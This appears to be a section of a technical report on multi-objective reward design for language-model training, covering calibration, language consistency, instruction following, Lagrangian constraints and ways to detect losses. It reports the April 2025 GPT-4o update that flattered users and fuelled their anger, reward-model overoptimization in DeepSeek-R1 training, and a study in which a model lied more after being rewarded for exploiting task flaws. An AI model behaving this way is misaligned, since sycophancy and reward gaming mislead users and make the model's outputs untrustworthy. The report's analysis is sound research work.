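The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.9 percentage points and on mathematics by 0.2. It also lengthened answers from 92 tokens to 249, because the model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the model used 113 tokens and its calibration error was still only 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

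One variant for mathematics began with supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis. It had the lowest calibration error, but its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the supervised stage caused the model to lose some of its earlier knowledge.

### Frankness in GPT-4o

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

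The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and more recent data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

As with correctness and timing, a new reward term can outweigh an old one without changing it. The primary reward may still be higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, but if the new term rewards user approval and users approve of flattery far more often, the flattering answer can receive the higher total reward.

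OpenAI's automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release checks tested for it. OpenAI decided to launch the model because users had responded well.

That response was weak evidence of safety. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward. If flattery raises the ratings, the model looks better in both training and the trial.

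The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then announced that behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could block a model's release even when the evidence was not quantitative. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes offer volunteers an early version. In an earlier statement, reproduced on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback.

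OpenAI did not publish measurements of how much more sycophantic the model had become, or of what users lost when the company restored the older version. It called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed the user-feedback reward while keeping the other changes. The user-feedback reward is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of the same name, describes a related failure. In one training run, a reward model estimated how helpful people would find an answer. The reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore limited the use of rewards of this kind, based on human preferences, to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

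In *FlowTTS-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained speech synthesis models to imitate a speaker's voice and scored the results on similarity to the speaker, intelligibility and sound quality. Optimising a single score often raised it at the expense of the others. They therefore used a weighted sum of all three, dividing each score by its standard deviation across the batch so that the weights would have their intended effect.

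### Reasoning in the user's language

DeepSeek trained an earlier model, R1-Zero, with equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read.

For R1, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

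language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 80% of the words are in the target language, the language consistency reward is 0.8. DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward, the model has a strong incentive to stay in the target language, because switching languages completely increases the total only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by nearly 100 percentage points.

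DeepSeek tested the reward by training a model of about seven billion parameters with and without it. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and remained stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on programming. DeepSeek accepted the drop in programming performance because people prefer readable reasoning. Even with the reward, R1 still occasionally mixed languages, according to a press release from Nature Asia (2025).

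The loss can be much larger in languages that a model knows less well. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports on three small models trained with GRPO on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) in five languages. The reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. The table shows selected results from before and after training.

| Model | Language | Accuracy | Words in that language |
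|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% → 70.9% | 82.9% → 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Thai | 58.3% → 74.6% | 94.2% → 84.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0% → 69.4% | 95.5% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8% → 39.7% | 98.8% → 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thai | 36.6% → 68.3% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| OLMo-2-1B | Ukrainian | 7.4% → 45.2% | 75.8% → 0.3% |

When a language disappeared, English replaced it, sometimes abruptly. Llama switched from Ukrainian to English between about step 100 and step 250, as its accuracy jumped. In one published example, the model reasoned in Ukrainian at step 100 and got the answer wrong, then reasoned in English at step 200 and got it right.

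This is what the covariance law predicts if the rollouts that drift into English by chance are correct more often than the others.

Problem difficulty also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 94.0% of its reasoning in Korean after 2,000 steps on the school problems. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on the MATH-500 test was 46.7% with the harder problems and 27.1% without them, though part of that difference may come from practice on harder mathematics. Both runs used the same reward and starting model, so a model that keeps a language when trained on one set of problems can still mostly lose it on another.

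The researchers tried several fixes for the Ukrainian run. A language consistency reward kept most of the reasoning in Ukrainian but noticeably reduced the gain in accuracy. They also sampled rollouts at a lower temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer. The model then seldom switched to English, so training had few English successes to reinforce. About 81% of its words were Ukrainian, and its accuracy on the school problems was 65.6% instead of 70.9%.

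Training on a mixture of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English also preserved about 80% of the Ukrainian, but accuracy fell to 63.5%. Adding only Korean left practically no Ukrainian in the model's reasoning on Ukrainian problems.

### Following instructions

People often tell a model how to present an answer, for example in fewer than 500 words or without commas. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added one to three such instructions to each of 420 mathematics problems and used a program to check whether the model followed them all. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed all the instructions on only 50.7% of the problems.

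*ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford University, tests whether models also follow instructions about their reasoning, such as which language to use. The open models it covers, including GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, each complied in less than 25% of cases, and they did worse on harder tasks.

Finished models with low scores might never have been good at following instructions, so Fu and colleagues trained four models themselves to test whether training for correct answers caused the problem. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where the losses were largest. "Imitation" means supervised training on worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model, and "mathematics" is the average accuracy on several tests.

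| Training | Obeyed all instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.6% |
| Imitation | 7.86% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 7.62% | 32.8% |
| GRPO only | 10.48% | 28.4% |
| GRPO with a format reward | 14.52% | 24.8% |

Imitation halved the share of problems on which the model followed instructions, and GRPO afterwards barely changed that share. GRPO without imitation lowered it less, by 5.5 percentage points. On the other three models, GRPO without imitation lowered the share by 0.5 to 1.9 points, which is two to eight problems out of 420 and could be chance. The untrained models also followed instructions on at most 16% of the problems, so the share had little room to fall. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the claim that a correctness reward erodes instruction following.

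The format reward added 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. Although it did not directly reward following the user's instructions, it restored most of the ability to do so that Qwen2.5-7B had lost, while the model's mathematics score fell by 3.6 points. It had little effect on the two models already specialised in mathematics.

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Models followed instructions less often when they reasoned for longer, but longer reasoning may simply indicate a harder problem. For a better test, they forced one model to keep reasoning each time it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer instructions it followed.

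They then repeated the instructions at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B followed them on 59.3% of the problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's share of correct answers fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, with almost no improvement in following the instructions. A reminder is easy to apply because it needs no training, but it can greatly reduce accuracy.

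Other results suggest that instruction following declines only slightly if training also covers it. DeepSeek included instruction-following data in the last stages of R1's training. On IFEval, a general test of whether models follow format instructions, R1 scored 83.3%, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base. On the math benchmark AIME, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. Instruction following improved in Lu and Jiang's 2026 experiments, which rewarded it along with other objectives.

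### Which losses were avoidable?

One way to sort these cases is by how much of the accuracy gain remained after the repair. The last column of the next table gives this remaining gain divided by the gain from training without the repair. The Ukrainian rows use the lower sampling temperature, and the last row uses the format reward.

| Property and test | Untrained | Trained, no repair | Trained, with repair | Gain kept |
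|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 96% |
| Calibration, mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 99% |
| Ukrainian, school problems | 53.8% | 70.9% | 65.6% | 69% |
| Ukrainian, MATH-500 | 35.6% | 47.6% | 37.4% | 15% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-7B | 13.6% | 28.4% | 24.8% | 76% |

Calibration was poor because the reward didn't include it. Stating a lower confidence doesn't make an answer less likely to be correct, so a model can be both accurate and calibrated if the designer rewards both.

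With the repairs that the researchers tried, Llama lost accuracy when it reasoned in Ukrainian, especially on MATH-500, where almost the whole gain disappeared. The model was evidently better at mathematics in English. A model that was better at Ukrainian might not have to trade accuracy for language, and DeepSeek's own model lost only a little performance. Llama also gained 16.3 points on the Thai school problems while keeping 84% of its reasoning in Thai, so a large gain does not always require a switch to English.

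The evidence that instruction following competes with accuracy is mixed. Repeating the instructions lowered accuracy, which suggests some conflict. But Fu and colleagues also found signs that one could improve without hurting the other when they trained a small model with different limits on the length of its answers. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the model followed the instructions on 16.9% of the problems and averaged 40.0% in mathematics. With about 8,000 tokens, the figures were 14.3% and 39.8%. The longer limit improved neither, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

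The table omits the GPT-4o update because OpenAI published no figures. If some users prefer flattery, a frank model can't earn the highest possible approval, so OpenAI probably gave up some approval when it restored the older version. But approval was only a stand-in for whether the model served its users well, and frankness may not have made it serve them any worse.

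## Can a constraint protect the secondary property better than a weight?

A constraint can hold a secondary property at a level the designer chooses, whereas a fixed weight often produces either all of the property or none of it. The designer sets a minimum, such as 60% of answers on time, and the training algorithm adjusts the weight to meet it, so the designer doesn't have to guess how much timing is worth relative to correctness. In experiments on language models, constraints gave gradual control over the length of answers. But the models often exceeded their limits in testing, and in one comparison the algorithm failed to enforce a constraint at all.

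### A weight that adjusts itself

With c for correctness and f equal to 1 for an answer on time and 0 for a late one, a designer who wants at least a share d of the answers on time can write the goal as

maximise E[c] subject to E[f] ≥ d

where E is the average over many answers. The standard method combines the two parts in one expression, the Lagrangian:

E[c] + λ × (E[f] − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training changes the policy to raise this expression. Since λ × d is the same for every answer, the model at any given moment simply trains on the additive reward c + λ × f. The difference is that λ, the Lagrange multiplier, changes after every batch of answers:

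λ ← max(0, λ + η × (d − share of the batch on time))

Here η is the step size. If too few answers are on time, λ rises and timing counts more. If more than enough are on time, λ falls, and when it reaches zero the model trains on correctness alone.

The invented model from earlier can either stop at its ten-second deadline and be correct 15% of the time, or stop at 23 seconds and be correct 50% of the time. If the designer requires 60% of answers on time, the most accurate way to comply is to stop at 23 seconds on 40% of puzzles, which gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.29.

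As before, no fixed weight singles out this mixture, because the best choice switches from always late to always on time at λ = 0.35. (The earlier threshold was 0.62 because late answers still received partial credit for timing.)

The multiplier finds the mixture only as an average over time. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the model always makes whichever choice currently earns more. It answers late for six batches, and λ climbs by 0.06 each time to 0.36. The following cycle then repeats:

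| Batch | λ | Model stops at | On time | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.36 | 10 s | 100% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 23 s | 0% | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.38 | 10 s | 100% | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 23 s | 0% | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.40 | 10 s | 100% | 0.36 |

The model is on time in three of five batches, exactly the required 60%, but no single version of it is on time 60% of the time.

A real model changes gradually, but it can overshoot for a similar reason. The on-time share starts to rise only after λ passes 0.35, and λ keeps growing until the share reaches 60%. By then λ is well above 0.35, so the share continues to rise until λ comes back down.

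In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this kind of training guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies and multipliers, not for the final ones. A developer who keeps only the last version of a model may therefore find the constrained property well above or below the required level. To steady their runs, Moskovitz and colleagues kept the multipliers between 0 and 1. They also used little momentum, because with more of it the multipliers stayed high long after the model had met the constraint.

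A model can also meet the constraint but serve its users worse. With the 60/40 mixture, 9% of answers are both correct and on time, compared with 15% if the model always stops at ten seconds. If late answers are worthless, the hard gate is the better reward. The constraint suits a designer who values late correct answers but wants to limit how often people wait for them.

### Constraints on learned scores

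Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop training from raising a score too far. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of text quality as a stand-in for human judgement.

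When they trained on either reward alone, the quality measure rose and then fell. They estimated the point where it began to fall when both rewards were used together, and set each reward's threshold to its value at that point. They then made staying close to the original model the main objective, subject to each reward reaching its threshold.

Over five runs per method, the constrained method produced better text than a weighted sum of the rewards, even though the researchers had chosen the weights for that sum from ten trial runs. It also held up better when they trained for three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, so the method requires finding good thresholds instead of good weights. The researchers found the thresholds by repeatedly checking the true quality measure, which in a real application would mean paying people for ratings.

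Another variant maximised the weighted sum while keeping each reward below its threshold. It did worse, probably because the objective and the constraints conflicted, which made training unstable.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) applies the constrained approach to safety. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping harm below a set limit.

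### Token budgets

More recent work has mostly constrained the length of answers. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise correctness while keeping the average answer within B tokens. The multiplier rises when the average length of a batch exceeds B and falls when it is below. Each answer of length L then earns

R = c − λ × max(0, (L − B) / B)

With B = 2,000 and λ = 0.3, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 if it is at most 2,000 tokens long, and 0.85 if it is 3,000 tokens long.

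The formula does not penalize length below the budget, whereas the exact Lagrangian does. When Liu and colleagues used the exact version, each token saved slightly increased the reward even if the answer was already short enough. Early in training, the answers collapsed to a few meaningless tokens and accuracy dropped sharply. The run later recovered, but its final answers were longer and less accurate than those from the version with no penalty below the budget.

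They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with four different budgets and no other changes. The table gives averages over four mathematics test sets.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| Budget of 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 |
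| Budget of 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |

Each cut in the budget shortened the answers and reduced accuracy somewhat, without the sudden jump that Singh saw between two weights. However, a model can shorten its reasoning by small amounts, so length may be easier to control gradually than pacing on a search puzzle.

A model can meet a constraint in training and still exceed it on different problems. All four models exceeded their budgets in the test. The constraint applied to the average over the training problems, where answers could not exceed about 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. The model with a budget of 2,000 averaged 1,556 tokens on the easier MATH problems and 3,976 on AIME. Another model, with a budget of 1,500, averaged 2,914, almost twice its budget.

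Some of this variation is deliberate. An average budget saves computation without cutting off difficult reasoning, because the model can spend more tokens on hard problems. But it doesn't guarantee that each answer will meet a user's deadline.

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit, which they describe as conservative, on how much reward their simplified penalty can lose compared with the best policy that meets the budget. For yes-or-no rewards, the loss is at most the budget divided by the maximum length. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum length of 4,000, that allows a loss of 50 percentage points of accuracy, so the guarantee is weak for their own experiments.

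### Does the multiplier beat a fixed weight?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *LEASH*. They trained each model twice, once with an adaptive multiplier and once with the multiplier fixed at the same starting value. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems, then tokens per answer.

| Model and target length | Untrained | Fixed | Adaptive |
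|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 4,000 | 33.1% / 15,727 | 31.5% / 6,635 | 33.9% / 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 | 75.5% / 19,553 | 73.5% / 15,953 | 74.6% / 14,428 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 | 75.5% / 19,553 | 69.9% / 12,072 | 70.1% / 12,042 |

The adaptive multiplier gave more accurate and shorter answers in the first two comparisons and made almost no difference in the third. The tightest target for the larger model lowered accuracy by more than five points with either method, so adapting the weight did not remove the trade-off. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed value per target, and a better one might have matched the adaptive multiplier in the first two comparisons. Every model again exceeded its target in testing.

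*LEASH* penalizes length only in correct answers, while *LACONIC* penalizes it in wrong answers too. *LEASH* gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, subtracts the length penalty, and raises any result below −1 to −1, so a wrong answer gets −1 at any length. In *LACONIC*, when every attempt at a problem is wrong and some exceed the budget, GRPO cancels λ just as it cancels a fixed weight. The pressure towards shorter wrong answers therefore stops only when λ is zero.

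### A constraint that the model never met

Lu and Jiang compared Lagrangian training with other methods. On their instruction-following task, the main objective was to obey the instructions, and the constraints were scores of at least 0.70 for helpfulness, measured by word count, and at least 0.85 for conciseness. The model obeyed more instructions than under any other method (0.755, against 0.693 with equal weights). It met the helpfulness constraint with a score of 0.736 but missed the conciseness constraint, ending at 0.582.

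The multiplier may have risen too slowly. It started at zero with a step size of 0.01, so a shortfall of 0.27 added only 0.0027 per update. At that rate, reaching 1 would take about 370 updates.

The conciseness measure may also have made the constraint impossible to sustain. An answer counted as concise only if it was shorter than the model's past average, so only about half of the answers could qualify once the length settled. To keep 85% of them concise, the model would have had to shorten its answers indefinitely, but the helpfulness constraint required a certain number of words.

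### Which objective comes first

A designer can also give one objective absolute priority. In this lexicographic ordering, a lower-ranked objective matters only when two policies tie on the higher-ranked one. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Joar Skalse and others, develops training methods for such orderings.

If correctness ranks first, a model that is correct 50.1% of the time and always late beats one that is correct 50.0% of the time and always punctual. Punctuality only breaks exact ties, which are rare while accuracy is still improving, so it may never affect training.

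Putting punctuality first avoids this problem because punctuality has a maximum. Once every answer is on time, the remaining policies are ranked by correctness. But in the two-choice example, the model would always stop at ten seconds and be correct only 15% of the time.

A tolerance makes the ordering less extreme. The designer could accept any policy within five percentage points of the best accuracy and choose the most punctual of these. In the example, accuracy could then fall from 50% to 45%, which would let the model answer one puzzle in seven on time. The tolerance is a constraint that sets a minimum accuracy, which rises as the model improves.

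*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead uses a fixed performance threshold. Its method keeps lowering the length budget as long as performance stays above that threshold, and a multiplier penalises any shortfall. This protects the main objective while training improves the secondary one, the reverse of *LACONIC*. It suits a designer who knows what accuracy is acceptable but not how short the answers can be.

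### Why a KL penalty is a poor substitute

A KL penalty is meant to preserve everything the model already does, including its pacing, but it does not measure pacing. It charges for the average of

log(π(a) / π_ref(a))

over the model's own answers a, where π is the current policy and π_ref the reference policy. The charge depends only on how much the probabilities have changed, whatever the change does to the model's behaviour.

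Suppose the reference model, when told that time is nearly up, answers with probability 0.9 and continues with probability 0.1. If training reverses these probabilities, the model will usually continue instead of answering on time, and the KL penalty, before multiplying by its weight β, is 1.76. Now suppose training changes only the wording. At 100 places in the text, the model had been choosing evenly between two equivalent words, and it now picks one of them 60% of the time. The penalty for this harmless change is 2.01, which is larger than the penalty for no longer answering on time.

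A β large enough to preserve the model's stopping decision therefore also makes it harder for the model to learn better ways of solving puzzles. If β is small, the model can still give up its pacing when the gain in correctness outweighs the penalty. This may have happened in Singh's curriculum, although doubts about his reference policy make that experiment hard to interpret.

Some training software adjusts β automatically to keep the total KL below a limit, as Moskovitz and colleagues did in their standard runs. This is also a constraint, but it limits the amount of change, so the same objection applies. A KL penalty is still useful when the designer can't list or measure everything worth preserving. For a property as easy to measure as answer time, a direct constraint is more precise.

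### Weights that follow the progress of training

Other methods change the weights during training without setting a required level. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, propose two. One rewards progress in hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results the models found so far cover. With two objectives, a model scoring 0.5 and 0.8 covers an area of 0.40. Another scoring 0.6 and 0.7 adds 0.07, because it extends the covered area by 0.1 in one direction up to a height of 0.7. The method multiplies the rewards in the next step by

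0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

which is 0.5 if there was no progress and about 0.6 in this example.

The same factor multiplies every reward term, so it does not change the balance between them. With GRPO's standard formula it should have no effect, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels any common factor. Lu and colleagues still report gains under GRPO in one setting, with accuracy rising from 0.832 to 0.850 and answer length falling from 701 tokens to 619. If their runs used the standard formula, these gains are probably due to chance. Across three algorithms and three sets of starting weights, the method was better on all three measures (accuracy, length and clarity) in four of nine comparisons.

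Their other method does change the balance. It uses the gradients to estimate how much the model improves overall from learning each objective, and gives more weight to the objectives that help most. They report that it beat fixed weights on Qwen3-8B. But dynamic weighting did not help when Lu and Jiang, who had both worked on that project, later tested it on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, where accuracy was declining. It ended with an accuracy of 0.361, compared with 0.359 for equal weights.

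### COVER

Lu and Jiang designed COVER to act on such declines. It builds on their covariance law, by which an update tends to raise an objective if the answers it reinforces score above average on that objective. After each batch, COVER calculates the covariance between each objective's reward and the strength with which the update reinforced each answer. It smooths this value over recent batches and compares it with a target:

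shortfall = max(0, target − smoothed covariance)

weight ← weight × exp(0.05 × shortfall)

The weight never falls, and it rises whenever the covariance is below the target. With a positive target, COVER can raise the weight before the covariance turns negative.

The table shows the effect of the accuracy target on MATH-500, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and three runs per setting. The second column is accuracy's share of the total weight at the end of training.

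| Target | Weight share | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 | 142 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, COVER cut the drop in accuracy by about a third, from 0.149 to 0.101, with some loss of conciseness. The gain in final accuracy is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But it is less than half of the accuracy lost by training on all three objectives rather than on accuracy alone, which gave a final accuracy of 0.535.

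COVER's successful runs look more like a schedule that steadily shifts weight to accuracy than a controller that responds when the covariance is too low. The covariance for accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. With a target of 0.15, which could have switched the adjustment on and off, COVER did not help.

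Lu and Jiang used the instruction-following task to test whether the timing of COVER's weight changes matters. COVER followed 71.4% of the instructions, and a run with COVER's average weights held fixed followed 67.6%. But the fixed run scored higher on helpfulness, 0.764 against 0.729, so it may only have traded some instruction-following for helpfulness. A run on MATH-500 with a constant high weight on accuracy would be a clearer test.

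In single runs on the same task and model, Lagrangian training and the smoothed Tchebycheff method both ended with slightly higher accuracy than COVER, about 0.44 against 0.42, but their answers were three to four times as long. The Lagrangian run used accuracy as the main objective, with constraints requiring conciseness and clarity of at least 0.9. If the higher accuracy depends on the extra tokens, both methods traded conciseness for accuracy.

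COVER also slowed the decline in programming, where the share of passing programs fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It did not prevent the decline in summarization. The summaries' coverage of the reference text fell by nearly half within ten steps, when COVER had raised the weight on coverage only from 33% to 35%. The weight reached 68% by the end of training, but coverage finished at 0.053, practically the same as without COVER. Once a model produces only four-word summaries, it has few better examples left to reinforce.

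A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, needed a lower target. A target of 0.10 raised its final accuracy from 0.299 to 0.449, but the 0.40 target made the drop over the first 210 steps worse than equal weights did. The target is therefore another setting that developers have to tune for each model.

### What a constraint on pacing would need

Singh reports no constrained run of the pacing experiment. Such a run would first need a measure of pacing that applies to individual answers, because his correlation describes a whole set of answers and can't be added to the reward for one attempt. The designer could constrain the share of answers on time if the goal is to meet deadlines, or the average relative error, |t − T| / T, if the goal is to use the whole budget.

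The designer also has to choose a constraint level that some policy can reach. Singh's budgets start at one second, enough for only about 28 tokens on his simulated clock, so a requirement that every answer be on time might be impossible to meet. The multiplier would then keep rising until timing dominated the reward and accuracy stopped mattering. Liu and colleagues prevent this in *LACONIC* by capping λ at B / (L_max − B), where L_max is the maximum length, so that a long correct answer never gets less reward than a short wrong one. But once λ reaches its cap, it acts as a fixed weight and no longer enforces the constraint.

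The starting value of the multiplier λ matters when the model already has the property. If λ starts at zero, training initially rewards only correctness, and the model may lose its pacing before λ has grown enough to protect it. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle are then late, a yes-or-no timing reward gives no signal at any λ. Starting λ high and letting it fall would protect pacing from the first step, but the model might stay punctual and inaccurate, as it did with Singh's additive reward at λ = 0.30.

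## How can a designer notice the loss before release?

A designer can notice the loss by measuring the secondary property separately throughout training, on problems the model has not trained on, because the total reward may stay flat while the property declines. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, describes a model trained to answer questions with a search tool. Its reward stayed at about 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward was a sum of several terms, and higher scores on the grounding and cost terms made up for the wrong answers.

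### Separate curves and held-out problems

Plotting each term separately would have exposed this trade-off. A designer can also plot properties that the reward leaves out. During training, Singh's software recorded the timing score, the overrun and the share of puzzles answered, and gave each a weight of zero when the reward didn't use it. The timing score could therefore be plotted even for a run that rewarded only correctness.

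A fault in the scoring code affects both these curves and the reward. Singh therefore ran the saved versions of each model (checkpoints) on his 498 held-out puzzles and checked the answers again with an exact solver. The second check corrected the scores of two early checkpoints whose logged rewards were unreliable.

Designers also need to test the trained and untrained models under the same conditions, preferably the ones users will have. In one of Verma's comparisons, a trained model with 14 billion parameters scored 16.7 points above its starting model when both always chose the most likely next token. With thinking mode on for both, it scored 23.6 points below the starting model.

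The test set has to be large enough to show the loss. With 36 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points. With 500 questions, the margin is 4.4 points. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a set of 500.

### A test for interference

Once each objective has its own curve, the designer needs a rule for telling a real decline from normal fluctuation. Lu and Jiang count a decline as interference only if the objective falls from its peak by more than both the noise floor and 15% of its observed range, and at least one other objective improves after that peak.

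The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of the changes between successive measurements. Suppose accuracy changes by −0.03, +0.02, −0.01 and +0.04. The median change is 0.005. The distances from it are 0.035, 0.015, 0.015 and 0.035, and their median is 0.025, so a fall of less than 0.025 counts as noise.

Lu and Jiang's runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and equal weights illustrate the test. On average over three runs, accuracy on MATH-500 started at 0.02, peaked at 0.50 and ended at 0.36. The range is 0.48, so the threshold is 0.072, and the fall of 0.14 is almost twice that. Clarity kept improving as accuracy fell, as the test also requires. Lu and Jiang don't give the noise floor for these runs. Only a noise floor above 0.14 would change the result, and accuracy would then have to jump by about that much between measurements only five steps apart.

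The 15% threshold was chosen after the study's results were known. Models trained on accuracy alone lost at most 11% of their range, while models trained on all three objectives lost between 23% and 45%. A different task might need a different threshold.

The rule also works poorly for a property that the model has from the start and only loses. If punctuality falls steadily from 90% to 88%, the observed range is two points and the fall is 100% of it, so only the noise floor prevents a false alarm. Similarly, one method on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model met the definition with a fall of 0.04 in accuracy, although Lu and Jiang call the case nominal. For a property like pacing, a designer would do better to decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.

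### Training on one objective at a time

A decline during combined training doesn't prove that the other objectives caused it, because reinforcement learning can be unstable with a single reward too. Lu and Jiang checked this by training the same model on each objective alone. The table shows the results at the end of training.

| Rewarded objective | Accuracy | Clarity | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
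| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell 0.059 from its peak when it was the only reward, and 0.141 when the model trained on all three objectives. Combining the objectives therefore accounts for nearly 60% of the drop. Some of the rest is probably measurement noise, because Lu and Jiang measured accuracy about 60 times per run on roughly 100 problems, and the highest of 60 noisy measurements is partly luck.

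The final accuracies differ by 0.176 and the drops from peak by only 0.082, because combined training also reached a lower peak (0.50 instead of 0.59). The interference test misses this part of the loss because it compares a run only with its own best result.

The control runs also show what each term contributes. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89, so the designer might have dropped the clarity term with little loss. Training on conciseness alone shortened the answers to two tokens, and none of the answers were correct.

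Singh trained a model on correctness alone but not one on timing alone. His model with the largest additive timing bonus reached an accuracy of 0.17. If a model rewarded only for timing had also reached 0.17, the correctness term would have added almost nothing to the accuracy of the model with the bonus.

Controls can also give reason to doubt that a reward caused a side effect. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models with rewards for misbehaviour and then tested them for side effects. One model lied more often after being rewarded for exploiting flaws in its tasks. However, training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks also increased lying, so that reward may not have been the cause.

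### When an average misleads

In one of Singh's runs, the model seemed to think longer when it had less time. The runs compared here used a Gaussian reward, where σ sets the penalty for early answers. The correlation between answer time and time budget was about +0.9 at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.10, but −0.19 at σ = 0.17. Singh also plotted the median answer time for each range of budgets, and the line for σ = 0.17 appeared to slope downwards.

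Singh rejects this reading for three reasons. If σ controlled the direction of pacing, a middle value should not reverse what both a higher and a lower value produce. He also ran each setting only once, with the same random seed, so he can't separate the effect of σ from luck. And the line joined medians that described the answers badly. On the shortest budgets, which averaged 5.4 seconds, the model gave a mixture of quick and slow answers, with a median time of 42 seconds and the middle half ranging from 19 to 55 seconds.

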